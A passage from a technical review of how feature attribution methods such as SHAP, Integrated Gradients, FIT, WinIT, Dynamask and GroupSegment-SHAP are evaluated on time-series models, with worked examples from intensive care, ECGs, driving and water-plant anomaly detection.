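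Retraining also takes considerable computation, because each attribution method and each share of removed cells needs newly trained models. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (2026) trains only one extra model, on randomly masked histories, and uses it for every deletion test. That model is used to masked inputs, but it is still not the model being explained. *TimeSliver* (2026) retrains on the top-ranked time points alone to test whether they are sufficient for the task. It warns that the result depends on whether the masked points are filled with zeros or estimated values, so retraining doesn't entirely remove the problem of choosing a filler.

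### Synthetic data with known informative cells

Testers can also build data in which they know where the relevant pattern is. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) describes a software package that adds a short pattern, such as a peak or an oscillation, to background noise and records its position. After training a model to tell the patterns apart, the tester checks whether the attribution's high scores fall inside the recorded window. One simple measure is the share of the total attribution that lies inside it.

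This test assumes that the model uses the planted pattern. Baer warns that the model may instead learn a shortcut if the generator leaves some other difference between the classes, the categories that the model must tell apart. In one of the four datasets in *AnchorMoE* (2026), for example, each sample has four channels and 128 time steps, with a 16-step pattern that identifies the class. The last channel also carries a weak offset that depends on the class, but the answer key doesn't mark it as evidence. If a model used the offset, a faithful attribution would lose points for including it.

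An attribution can also score lower because the model uses only part of the information marked in the answer key. To recognise a temperature that steps up for an hour, a model may use only the moment of the step, so a faithful attribution would leave most of the hour unmarked. Synthetic data therefore show where the information is, which is only indirect evidence of what the model used.

### Scores that depend on the class

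If both tests worked well, they should usually agree. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, had already found that deletion scores differed between classes in four real datasets. They suggested that a filler can resemble one of the classes. If the model treats a flat line as a sign of a healthy machine, flattening the signal will weaken a "faulty" prediction but may strengthen a "healthy" one, even if the attribution is correct in both cases.

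A second study, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025), examined the effect in synthetic data. Each series had 150 steps, with a level shift, pulse, wave or trend planted at a random position. In four datasets, the pattern was twice as high in class 1 as in class 0. In the other four, it was twice as long, at 60 steps instead of 30. The researchers trained two types of network on 1,000 series per dataset and applied plain gradients, IG and a method that blanks out parts of the input. They scored every attribution both by its overlap with the planted pattern and by deletion with zeros or random noise.

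Overlap scores were better for class 1, the higher or longer pattern, in seven of the eight datasets, and more than twice as good in two of those. Deletion scores were better for class 0 in six of the eight. The correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.291, so an attribution's result on one test was a poor guide to its result on the other. The study covers only simple, single-variable series and doesn't establish which score was closer to what the networks used. But it shows that the tests can contradict each other even in about the easiest setting one could design.

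Averages can hide such differences, particularly when one class is rare. If an attribution method has a degradation score of 0.6 for stable patients and 0 for deteriorating ones, and 5% of predictions are for deteriorating patients, the average is 0.57. In their first study, Baer and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for the gap between classes. With two classes, the penalty is half the gap, or 0.3 here. Reporting the two scores separately would be simpler and give the hospital more information.

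### Randomising the model's weights

An explanation of a trained model should change when the model loses what it has learned. To check this, the tester replaces the learned weights with random numbers, usually layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputes the attribution after each step. If the new attribution still resembles the original, it depends partly on something other than what the model learned.

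In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 12 attribution methods on a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from electrocardiograms (ECGs). The correlation with the original map fell to nearly zero for most methods, but not for three, including SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input.

Yet SmoothGrad did best in the study's deletion test, which replaced the 30% of each ECG that a method ranked highest and measured how well the models could still separate patients with a condition from those without it. With SmoothGrad's ranking, the score fell from above 0.95 to about 0.50, which is chance level. With GradCAM, a method based on a network's internal activations, it fell only to 0.92. SmoothGrad's maps may partly follow the shape of the heartbeat, which would matter to almost any ECG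 model, but the study didn't test this.

The randomisation test can expose a bad method, but passing it doesn't show that a method is good. A program that turned the weights into meaningless scores would pass, because its output would change whenever the weights did. Researchers can also use an untrained model to check a faithfulness measure. Šimić and colleagues did this with their own score, which stayed below 0.01 for all 23 fillers.

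### Intervening on an input

In an intervention test, the tester makes one change to the input and predicts how it should affect the explanation. Suppose an analyst changes the recorded age of a lactate sample from 22 hours to one hour, leaves everything else unchanged, and sees the risk score rise from 0.2 to 0.5. An attribution that uses the one-hour-old sample as its baseline should then assign the age a nonzero contribution. The changed input could also plausibly occur in practice, which is rarely true of a heavily masked series.

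The size of the credit needn't match the size of the change, because attribution methods divide an interaction's effect among the readings involved. The test also covers only one cell at a time. The same principle applies when testers swap one sensor's recording for another or edit the text a model writes before it acts.

*On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Balestra, Li and Müller, 2023) is an early study of this kind for time series. The researchers took five datasets with one variable each and placed every series at the start, middle or end of a larger grid of random noise. They expected an attribution to rank the cells of the series in the same order wherever the series was placed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, IG scored 0.03 to 0.32 for transformers and 0.77 to 0.95 for LSTMs, an older type of network that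 reads a series step by step. The LSTM scores were high mostly because the attributions were concentrated on the last time steps.

In a second test, Balestra and colleagues swapped the column that held the series with a column of noise and expected the attribution to move with the series. For transformers, IG's agreement was 0.12 to 0.45. However, they trained separate models on the swapped data, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the models. The ECG study suggests that these differences could explain much of it. Arends and colleagues trained the same network ten times for each of nine diagnoses, changing only the random starting weights, and for most methods the average correlation between the resulting maps was just 0.41 to 0.65. Their study is later and used a much larger dataset, but it didn't repeat the shifting or swapping test.

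### Asking people

People can judge whether an explanation is clear and whether it helps them. Arends and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians rated the helpfulness of ECG heat maps at 0.66 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3. A stricter test would measure whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it. Both tests are useful before a hospital starts using heat maps, but neither measures whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

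Asking experts whether the highlighted region is medically correct doesn't test whether the network used that region. A cardiologist knows which part of an ECG indicates atrial fibrillation, but doesn't know which part a particular network used. If a program ignored the network and always highlighted the region described in textbooks, cardiologists would approve of its maps for a good model, a model that had learned a recording artefact, and a model with random weights. Their approval is therefore evidence only that an explanation is plausible.

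## What do SHAP and Integrated Gradients miss about time?

### The right moment but the wrong variables

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested whether attribution methods could find the informative cells in time series with many variables. They generated grids of 50 variables by 50 time steps, filled with noise, waves or drifting signals. In most designs, they made some cells informative by adding 1 to them in one class and subtracting 1 in the other. These cells formed, for example, a box in the middle of the grid or a box that moved from sample to sample. In the "rare" designs, fewer than 5% of cells were informative. Combining the designs with the background signals gave 70 datasets.

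The researchers trained four types of network and applied ten attribution methods, including IG and three methods based on Shapley values. They reported results only for networks that classified more than 95% of samples correctly. The methods often found the right time steps but then highlighted nearly every variable in them. Suppose five of the 50 variables are informative at one step and the attribution map highlights all 50. Its recall (the share of informative variables that it highlights) is 100%, but its precision (the share of highlighted variables that are informative) is only 10%. A nurse using this map would know when something happened but not which variables to check.

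The attribution method mattered less than the type of network. For LSTMs, deleting the top-ranked cells reduced accuracy about as much as deleting cells in a random order. The researchers had generated the data themselves, so they could fill deleted cells with draws from the original distribution. Unfamiliar inputs are therefore an unlikely cause of the LSTM result. The maps were much better when the researchers gave the whole grid to an image network, or reshaped it into a series with a single variable. They concluded that the methods fail when a network handles time and variables as separate dimensions, but left the mathematical reason open.

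As with other synthetic tests, a faithful map can have low recall if the network needs only part of the box. Low precision is harder to reconcile with a faithful map, because the cells outside the box contained only background signal. A faithful map would highlight them only if the network responded to that background, which even an accurate network may do to some extent.

Ismail and colleagues proposed a remedy called Temporal Saliency Rescaling (TSR), which scores time steps and variables separately. If $R(X)$ is the attribution map for a grid $X$, and $X^{(t)}$ is the same grid with every variable at step $t$ set to zero, the score of the step is

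$$\Delta_t=\sum_{s,d}\left|R_{s,d}(X)-R_{s,d}(X^{(t)})\right|$$

The score of step $t$ is the total change in the map when TSR masks that step. For each step whose score exceeds a threshold, TSR then masks the variables one by one and measures the change in the same way. A cell's final score is the product of its step's score and its variable's score.

TSR improved the maps, but they remained poor. The researchers combined precision and recall into a score where 1 is perfect. For a convolutional network for time series, TSR raised the score of plain gradients from 0.331 to 0.399 when the box was fixed, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. It did not help SmoothGrad.

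The published algorithm is also ambiguous. Its comment line describes masking a variable at one time step, but its formula sets the variable to zero throughout the series. For an intensive-care week with 100 steps above the threshold, one prediction needs about 25,000 extra maps under the first reading and about 2,250 under the second. The second reading, however, gives each variable a single score for the whole week. If blood pressure mattered at 2 p.m. and lactate at 4 p.m., the product of the time and variable scores would also highlight lactate at 2 p.m. and blood pressure at 4 p.m.

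### A trend has no cell of its own

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) points out that even a perfect version of TSR would return one number per cell. Such a map cannot record that two cells matter because of the difference between them.

If a model adds 0.01 to the risk for every beat per minute by which the current heart rate exceeds the earlier one, the patient whose rate climbs from 70 to 100 in four hours has 0.3 added to the risk. With a baseline of 80 for both readings, SHAP and IG attribute 0.2 to the current rate and 0.1 to the earlier rate, so the map shows a normal heart rate of 70 raising the risk. This is correct, because a lower starting point makes the climb steeper, but a nurse could understand it only if she already knew that the model compares the two readings.

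The formulas for SHAP and IG don't use the order of the cells. If someone shuffled the grid before computing the scores, and the model undid the shuffle before making its prediction, every cell would keep its score.

### When one reading leads to the next

A reading can also affect the output through a later reading, which is called a mediated effect. For example, if a drug given at 2 p.m. raises blood pressure at 3 p.m., the drug affects an alarm model's output even if the model uses only blood pressure. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that SHAP, IG and most related methods confuse mediated effects with direct ones.

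The paper defines a direct effect with a "model dependency graph". The graph has an arrow from an input cell to a forecast only if, in realistic data, the forecast still varies with that cell once all the other inputs are known. An explanation should give a cell a score above zero if it has an arrow, and zero otherwise.

The paper's test uses only two readings, in which the second follows the first: $x_2=\delta x_1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Model 1 uses only reading 2. Model 2 uses both readings. Model 3 uses reading 2 plus the gap between reading 2 and the value that reading 1 predicts for it. For model 3, the paper removes the noise, so that $x_2$ is always exactly $\delta x_1$ and the gap is always zero. The scores are the average size of the credit given to reading 1, ignoring its sign:

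| Model | Output | Does reading 1 have an arrow? | KernelSHAP | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\beta x_2$ | no | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | $\beta x_2+\gamma x_1$ | yes | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 3 | $\beta x_2+\gamma(x_2-\delta x_1)$ | no | 0.20 | 0.20 |

We can check these numbers against the plain gradients the paper also reports, which are 0.50 for model 2 and 0.25 for model 3, so $\gamma$ and $\delta$ must both have magnitude 0.5. If reading 1 follows a standard normal distribution and the baseline is zero, its distance from the baseline averages about 0.80. Multiplying the gradients by this distance gives IG scores of 0.40 and 0.20.

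Both methods correctly distinguish model 1 from model 2. In model 1, reading 1 affects the output only through reading 2, and both methods give it no credit. The paper says that they confuse mediated and direct effects in this case, but its proof examines a different quantity, the expected output when only reading 1 is known. With the same values and $\beta=1$, that quantity would give reading 1 a score of about 0.40 in model 1, where KernelSHAP gave it 0.00. The table does partly support the general claim, because ShapTime, a version of SHAP for time series, gave reading 1 a score of 1.27 in model 1. But KernelSHAP and IG err only in model 3.

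KernelSHAP and IG therefore leave out mediated effects, and whether that is a fault depends on the question. An engineer who wants to know which inputs the alarm model uses should see zero for the drug, because editing the drug record alone would not change the model's output. The same zero would mislead a doctor who wants to know why the risk fell, because the pressure would have stayed low without the drug.

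### Should an explanation cover inputs that never occur?

The paper requires two models to receive the same attributions if they give the same output for every input that occurs in realistic data. When $x_2$ is always $\delta x_1$, the extra term in model 3 is always zero, so models 1 and 3 meet this condition. Reading 1 scores 0.00 in model 1, so it should also score 0.00 in model 3, and the scores for model 3 therefore count as errors.

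With $\beta=1$, readings of $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$ and a baseline of zero, both models output 1, but the methods explain that output differently:

| Method | Model 1: credit for readings 1 and 2 | Model 3: credit for readings 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP or IG | 0 and 1 | −0.5 and 1.5 |
| SHAP with conditional replacement | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

KernelSHAP runs the model on impossible inputs, such as $x_1=2$ with $x_2=0$. IG uses only realistic inputs here, since every point between the baseline and the input satisfies $x_2=\delta x_1$. But its gradient measures how the output would change if reading 1 changed while reading 2 stayed fixed, which never happens in the data.

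Conditional replacement treats the two models alike, but it credits reading 1 in model 1, which doesn't use that reading. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) object to conditional replacement for this reason in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish an object's true property from the value fed into the program. They argue that an explanation should change one value and leave the others unchanged, because the program's output depends only on the values fed in, regardless of causal relationships in the outside world.

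That distinction matters a great deal for sensors. The number in the grid normally matches the patient's heart rate, but a loose electrode can make it wrong. If a fault makes reading 2 jump from 1 to 3 while reading 1 stays at 2, model 1 outputs 3 and model 3 outputs 4. An engineer choosing between the two models would want to know about this difference before the sensor fails. KernelSHAP and IG show it using only normal data, but any method that follows the paper's rule cannot.

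*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* also proposes a check for real data, but this check conflicts with the paper's conclusion about model 3. Under the check, if an explanation shows no arrow from a reading, changing that reading while holding the others fixed should leave the forecast unchanged. But changing reading 1 from 2 to 0 raises model 3's output from 1 to 1.5.

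The definition of the graph causes a further problem when two readings determine each other exactly, because neither tells us anything new once the other is known. Taken literally, the definition then removes both arrows, even though the output varies with the readings. Duplicate sensors would both score zero, and the scores could not add up to the output.

There is still a good argument for staying close to realistic data. If the two readings never separate in training, every value of $\gamma$ fits the training data equally well, so the value a network learns may depend on its random starting weights. Two networks that behave identically on every patient could then have quite different maps, which may partly explain why ECG maps varied so much between repeated training runs of the same network. A doctor who wants to know why an alarm sounded on ordinary data gains nothing from a score that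 reflects the starting weights. The engineer does need to know about this, because the learned value of $\gamma$ will determine the output when the sensor fails. Even for the engineer, a more direct test is to freeze, delay or drop one reading and rerun the model.

Chen and colleagues described a choice between explanations that are "true to the model" and those that are "true to the data". The choice is hard to avoid with time series because two heart-rate readings taken five minutes apart are almost never independent. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) called the debate ongoing. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat it as a modelling choice and ask researchers to report which option they used.

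Chen and colleagues suggest avoiding the choice by rewriting the inputs as independent factors. In the two-reading example, one could replace reading 2 with its surprise, the amount by which it differs from $\delta x_1$. For the normal readings above, reading 1 then gets all the credit in both models, because its credit now includes the mediated effect. When the fault occurs, the surprise gets a credit of 2 in model 1 and 3 in model 3. The explanations therefore differ only when the models behave differently. For a real patient, however, this would first require a good model of how hundreds of readings depend on earlier ones.

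### A new map every five minutes

An alarm model that updates its risk score every five minutes has a separate attribution map for each update. Yadav and Subbian compared 14 attribution methods on their circulatory-failure model, using two consecutive time steps during a failure from each of two patients. The maps from SHAP-type methods, Integrated Gradients and several others differed considerably between the two steps, although a patient's condition rarely changes much in five minutes. The gradient and SHAP-type methods also assigned most of the attribution to the current time step and almost none to earlier ones, so their maps would show a doctor very little about early signs of the failure.

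The maps may still be faithful. Because laboratory values are copied forward, the current row can already contain the latest lactate result. If the model uses the value in that row, the earlier copies should get no attribution, for the same reason that reading 1 should get none in model 1. Maps for consecutive predictions would also differ simply because the current row has moved down by one. Yadav and Subbian judged the maps by eye and ran no deletion test, so their study shows that the maps are hard to use but not that they misrepresent the model.

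They report that with some methods that mask or shuffle cells, later readings influenced the map for an earlier prediction. A simpler explanation is probably that they made a mistake in computing or extracting the maps. Their model cannot use later readings, so changing those readings should not affect the prediction, and the maps should give them no credit.

Yadav and Subbian also found no clear way to combine the maps, and ask whether to average them, merge them over a rolling window or do something else. The choice affects what a doctor sees. If lactate raises the risk by 0.2 at one step and lowers it by 0.2 at the next, its average credit is 0 with the signs kept and 0.2 with them dropped. Jang and colleagues, who developed a time-aware version of IG called TIMING, note that many attribution methods for time series report only the size of a contribution, which makes a signed average impossible.

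Analysts also have to choose how to align the attribution maps from successive predictions. Aligning them by clock time shows how much a particular reading, such as the one at 3 p.m., contributed to all the later predictions. Aligning them by the age of each reading shows how old the readings that influence predictions usually are. With either alignment, a rolling average can hide a reading that mattered for only one alarm.

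Because SHAP and IG satisfy the linearity axiom, their maps can be averaged or subtracted with an exact meaning, provided that all the maps use the same baseline. The average of the maps is the attribution for the average risk, and the difference between two maps is the attribution for the change in risk, minus any change in the baseline's risk. If the score rose from 0.3 at 4:00 to 0.7 at 4:10, subtracting the first map from the second shows which cells account for the rise. That is closer to what a nurse wants to know when an alarm sounds, although Yadav and Subbian didn't test it.

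They recommend methods that learn a smooth mask over the whole series, such as Dynamask. Smoothness makes a map easier to read, but the method imposes it, so it is not evidence about the model. FIT and WinIT, two other methods built for time series, avoided the supposed error in model 3 of the two-reading test, but they also gave reading 1 no credit in model 2, even though that model uses it.

### Showing only the last frame

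Driving researchers face the same surplus of maps, and one way to deal with it is to show only some. *TuringPAI* (2026), a paper by the carmaker XPeng, describes a model that plans six seconds of driving from seven cameras. The model takes four frames from each camera at 12 frames per second, so its input is 28 images covering a quarter of a second. The paper applies IG to the planned path and shows the result for seven images, the last frame from each camera.

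The maps highlight sensible things, such as the car ahead, a cyclist and a traffic signal. They are used to compare two versions of the model, one of which compresses all four frames into a short summary built around the last one. The comparison is meant to test whether the compressed version keeps the visual evidence that matters for the path. But the maps leave out the earlier frames, where compression could most easily lose information. For example, it takes at least two frames to show that the gap to the car ahead is closing.

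The compressed version's average and final position errors stay within 1.2% of the full version's, so it evidently keeps most of the information it needs. Those errors don't measure how much either version relies on the earlier frames. XPeng could measure this by applying IG to all four frames and summing the absolute scores in each. If the first three frames together accounted for 40% of the total, the published maps would omit that share of the explanation.

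## Do attribution methods built for time series do better?

The formulas for SHAP and IG ignore the order of the cells, so researchers have tried to account for time by changing some part of the method. FIT and WinIT define the importance of each reading differently. Dynamask and conditional attribution replace removed readings with more plausible values. TimeSHAP, WindowSHAP and GroupSegment-SHAP score units larger than cells, and TIMING changes the path that IG follows from the baseline. Nearly every paper reports that its own method performs best. But the papers use different tests, and two that share a hospital task rank the methods in almost opposite order.

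### Scoring a change in the prediction

FIT (Feature Importance in Time) measures how much of the latest change in a prediction a new observation explains. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, define the score of a set of variables $S$ at step $t$ as

$$I(x_S,t)=\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y|X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y|X_{0:t-1})\bigr)-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y|X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y|X_{0:t-1},x_{S,t})\bigr)$$

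The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The first term compares the model's current prediction with its prediction one step earlier. The second compares the current prediction with the one the model would make if $S$ were the only new information.

Suppose a patient's risk rises from 0.2 to 0.6 within an hour. The first term is 0.38. If the new blood pressure alone would have raised the risk to 0.5, the second term is 0.02 and blood pressure scores 0.36. If the new heart rate alone would have left the risk at 0.2, heart rate scores 0. A reading that alone would have lowered the risk to 0.1 scores −0.37.

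To calculate the second term, FIT needs values for the variables outside $S$. It draws them from a generator, a second neural network that predicts the next readings from the earlier ones. It adjusts the draws to fit the value of $S$. This is a form of conditional replacement, so FIT can also assign importance to a sensor that the model never uses, if that sensor's reading reveals the reading of one the model does use.

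Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on synthetic series with three variables. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 when a method ranks all the informative cells first. In the easiest dataset, the correct label changes as soon as a spike appears in the first variable. FIT scored 0.866 and IG 0.671, but a simple method that swaps each reading for one drawn from the data scored 0.932. In a harder dataset, a hidden state determined which variable mattered. FIT scored 0.171 there, which was clearly better than IG's 0.041 but still far from 1.

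FIT credits a reading only for a change in the prediction at the same step. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021) showed this limit in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* by delaying the change of label until two steps after the spike. FIT's AUPRC fell from 0.803 in their version of the original test to 0.002. FIT doesn't credit the spike when it arrives because the prediction hasn't changed yet, and when the prediction changes two steps later, FIT credits only the readings from that later step.

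Their own method, WinIT, looks at later predictions too. It removes a variable from step $a$ up to the prediction at step $b$, and then removes it again starting one step later. The score of the reading at $a$ is the difference:

$$I(S,a,b)=i(S)_a^b-i(S)_{a+1}^b$$

Here $i(S)_a^b$ is the change in the prediction at $b$ when a generator replaces every value of $S$ from $a$ to $b$. For the reading at $b$ itself, the second term drops out. Suppose the predicted risk at 5 p.m. is 0.6. Replacing all blood pressures from 2 p.m. on would lower it to 0.3, and replacing only those from 3 p.m. on would lower it to 0.5. The 2 p.m. reading's score is the difference between these two drops, 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. WinIT averages these scores over a window of later predictions.

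Removing the later readings as well makes sense, because a low pressure at 3 p.m. would otherwise provide most of the information in the 2 p.m. reading. WinIT also leaves the other variables at their actual values, so a sensor that the model never uses gets a score of zero. On the delayed-spike data, WinIT's AUPRC was 0.996. But two general methods also scored higher than FIT on this data. IG scored 0.421, and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through a network's layers, scored 0.883.

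WinIT's user has to choose a window that covers the delay. In the synthetic test, the score rose sharply once the window reached three steps, the length of the planted delay plus the current step. Leung and colleagues' main results used a ten-step window, which would cover less than an hour in an alarm model that updates every five minutes. A drug or an infection can take longer than that to act. FIT and WinIT also both gave a score of zero to a reading that the model used in the three-model test described earlier, so attribution methods that account for time can still be unfaithful to the model.

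### Replacing readings with more plausible values

Dynamask learns which cells it can blur without changing the prediction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, give each cell a mask value $m_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1. In one version, the blurred reading is

$$m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i}+(1-m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i}$$

where $\mu_{t,i}$ is the variable's average over the neighbouring time steps. A mask value of 1 keeps the reading and 0 replaces it with the local average. Starting from an initial mask, the method repeatedly adjusts the values to keep two quantities small. The first is the difference between the original prediction and the prediction for the blurred series. The second is $\|\mathrm{vecsort}(M)-r_a\|^2$, which compares the sorted mask values with a list in which a chosen share $a$ are ones and the rest zeros. This pushes the mask towards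 a clear yes or no for each cell.

The user therefore largely chooses how many cells to highlight. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest starting with a small share of the cells and raising it, so that cells appear in order of importance.

Replacing readings with local averages reveals the importance of short events better than that of steady levels. If a heart rate reads 80, 120 and 80 in successive minutes, a three-minute average replaces the peak with about 93. But if a patient's lactate has been 4 mmol/L throughout the series, its local average is also 4. Dynamask can then drop the lactate readings without changing the model's output, even if the high lactate is the main reason for the alarm.

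In the tests by Leung and colleagues, Dynamask had the highest AUPRC on the hidden-state data, 0.278 against 0.260 for WinIT. But Dynamask gives many cells the same score, and the usual straight-line interpolation between tied points on the precision-recall curve inflates its AUPRC. Without interpolation, its AUPRC was 0.038, while the other methods' values hardly changed.

Conditional attribution takes its replacements from real recordings. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, start from a detector $f$ that gives a window of readings $W$ an anomaly score. To explain the role of sensor $j$, they search normal operation for the $K$ windows in which the other sensors behaved most similarly. They then insert sensor $j$'s readings from each of these windows and average the fall in the anomaly score:

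$$\hat\phi_j=\frac1K\sum_{W'}\bigl[f(W)-f(W^{(-j)},W'_j)\bigr]$$

$W^{(-j)}$ stands for the actual readings of all the other sensors. The search compares compressed versions of the windows, because distances between thousands of raw values are unreliable. One variant uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that compresses and reconstructs its input, and the other uses UMAP, which maps complex data into a few dimensions.

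Suppose an attacker makes a tank's level sensor report 800 mm while the flows and valves are consistent with 500 mm. The similar normal windows contain levels near 500 mm. If replacing the reported levels with those values lowers the anomaly score from 0.9 to 0.1, the level sensor gets an attribution score of 0.8.

Conditional attribution differs from SHAP with conditional replacement, which split the credit between radar and camera when both read 10 m/s and the model used only the radar. Conditional attribution would give both sensors 0, because 10 m/s is the radar reading one would expect given the camera's. It measures how far a sensor's reading departs from the others, in units of the model's output. This helps identify a manipulated sensor but doesn't show which sensor an ordinary prediction relied on.

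The main test used SWaT, a small water treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators, where researchers had staged attacks on known components. Each method's score was the share of attacked components that it ranked in its top three. The VAE variant scored 0.537, compared with 0.393 for ShaTS and 0.055 for KernelSHAP. The VAE variant's results were uneven across attacks, as it found every attacked component in 17 of 36 attacks and none in 14.

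KernelSHAP performed at about chance level on both datasets. Picking three of 51 components at random would find 0.059 of the attacked ones on average, slightly more than KernelSHAP's 0.055. On the second dataset, which has ten variables, a random choice of three would score 0.30, and KernelSHAP scored 0.311. It may have had too few samples or an unsuitable setup, so the gap between 0.055 and 0.537 is weak evidence about conditional replacement. The comparison with ShaTS is more informative, but ShaTS differs from conditional attribution in more than its replacement values, because it computes Shapley values and conditional attribution changes one sensor at a time. Mishra and colleagues directly compare similar windows with random ones only in example heat maps, where the similar windows give a cleaner picture.

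They also prove an upper bound on the difference between the marginal and conditional scores. This bound grows with the distance between the two replacement distributions. They call the difference the bias of the marginal score, but the bound doesn't show which of the two scores is wrong.

The SWaT labels record which component the attackers manipulated, but the detector may have reacted to something else. If a false tank level causes a pump to stop and the detector responds to the missing flow, a faithful attribution would rank the flow sensor first and be marked wrong. The test therefore measures how well an attribution helps find the physical cause, which is what a plant operator wants, and measures faithfulness only indirectly. The same applies to a trial on a blast furnace with over 100 sensors, where process engineers confirmed the highlighted sensor groups in nearly all the anomalies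 they examined.

Longer histories made the results worse. The VAE variant's score was 0.592 with windows of five time steps, 0.537 with 50 and 0.287 with 200.

### Scoring blocks instead of cells

Shapley values become much easier to compute when the players are blocks of cells. If we divide the ten variables in the earlier grid into two groups of five, and its 100 time steps into ten segments of ten, the 1,000 cells become 20 blocks of 50 cells each. The number of coalitions falls from about $10^{301}$ to $2^{20}$, or roughly a million, and a computer could evaluate all of them for a small model.

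According to *GroupSegment-SHAP*, TimeSHAP scores whole time steps, and WindowSHAP scores windows of consecutive steps. Both make the count smaller, but a time step that contains blood pressure, lactate and 200 other values still leaves a nurse asking which one mattered. GroupSegment-SHAP divides the grid in both directions:

1. It measures the statistical dependence between every pair of variables in the training data and clusters the variables into groups.
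2. For each group, it looks for the moment at which the distribution of readings before and after differs most. If the difference passes a significance threshold, it splits the series there and repeats the search in both halves.
3. Each combination of a group and one of its segments becomes a block.
4. It adds the blocks in random orders, filling absent ones with averages, and takes each block's average marginal contribution as its score.

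In a dataset on electricity transformers, this reduced 896 cells (128 steps of seven variables) to about 24 blocks on average. A block can also contain a trend. For the patient whose heart rate climbed from 70 to 100, a block containing both readings gets the full 0.3, and the map no longer marks a normal heart rate of 70 as a danger sign. However, the block's score doesn't show that the rise was the reason, and contributions of opposite sign within a block cancel out.

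The groups reflect the data, so they may not match how the model combines its inputs. Two sensors that nearly always agree are likely to be grouped together. If a car's radar and camera share a group, the map cannot show that the model ignores the camera.

*GroupSegment-SHAP* compares the methods by deleting the top-ranked cells and measuring how much the model's error grows. On the transformer data, its method scored 26.5, compared with 24.4 for its closest rival, TSHAP (another window method), 17.3 for WindowSHAP, 14.9 for TimeSHAP and 10.3 for KernelSHAP. It also came first on data from phone motion sensors, ECGs and share prices. Another test on the transformer data suggests that grouping the variables matters more than choosing where to split the series. Scoring each variable separately reduced the score from 25.9 to 18.2, while splitting the series into the same number of fixed segments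 reduced it only to 23.3.

The deletion test favors methods that use blocks because it spreads each block's score evenly over its cells, so it tends to delete a whole block before moving on to the next. As the work on ROAR showed, removing solid patches can destroy more information than removing scattered cells. KernelSHAP may also have had too few samples. All methods had the same sampling budget, at most 50 in the run-time test, and 50 coalitions are far too few to separate 896 cells. If the deletion test used a similar budget, KernelSHAP's low score is due more to the budget than to the choice of cells as players.

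In a separate test with planted patterns, the cells highlighted by GroupSegment-SHAP overlapped most with the correct ones, scoring 0.403 against 0.324 for the next-best method. The planted patterns were combinations of a variable group and a time segment, which the paper acknowledges may favour its own method.

Traffic data can be grouped by place and by time. *Discovering the Precursors of Traffic Breakdowns Using Spatiotemporal Graph Attribution Networks* (Mo, Liao and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to forecast traffic on four lanes of Interstate 24 in Tennessee, using 0.1-mile stretches of road and ten-second intervals. Its version of SHAP draws one mask for places and another for times, then fits a weighted linear model to the results. With 100 places and 12 time steps, the method scores 112 units instead of 1,200. But separate scores for places and times can't identify a combination,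 such as the merging lane two minutes ago.

The study shows maps for two locations. In both, the most influential neighbours were not always the closest, and the researchers conclude that the lane next to a merging area is a main source of congestion. They ran no deletion test and had no known answer to check the maps against. In the abstract, they also name abrupt braking as a major cause of breakdowns, but the model's inputs were only flow, speed and density, and they report no measurement of braking. The masks set removed values to zero, so unless the researchers rescaled the data first, a removed speed would have the same value as the speed of stationary traffic.

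### Changing the path of Integrated Gradients

Jang and colleagues object that IG with a zero baseline shrinks every reading by the same factor, so the pattern over time keeps its shape along the whole path. The gradients never show what happens when one reading changes and its neighbours don't. TIMING therefore keeps random segments of the series at their actual values while the rest travel from zero. With a mask $M$ that is 1 for travelling cells and 0 for the others, the attribution for one mask is

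$$x_{t,d}\,M_{t,d}\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(\alpha(M\odot x)+(1-M)\odot x\bigr)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,d\alpha$$

and the symbol $\odot$ means multiplication cell by cell. TIMING averages this over all the masks in which the cell travels. To save time, it draws a new mask at each point along the path instead of repeating the whole calculation. In the hospital data, it keeps 50 segments of 10 to 48 hours on a grid of 48 hours and 32 variables, which leaves roughly six cells in ten at their actual values at any point.

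The toy driving model $f=0.5\,r_1+r_2c_2$ shows the effect when $r_1=1$, $r_2=2$ and $c_2=1$. Plain IG attributes 1 to $r_2$, because the camera reading $c_2$ rises from zero along with it. If $c_2$ stays at 1, $r_2$ gets 2. If each case occurs in half of the masks, $r_2$ averages 1.5, and by the same reasoning so does $c_2$. With 0.5 for $r_1$, the attributions add up to 3.5, although the output is only 2.5.

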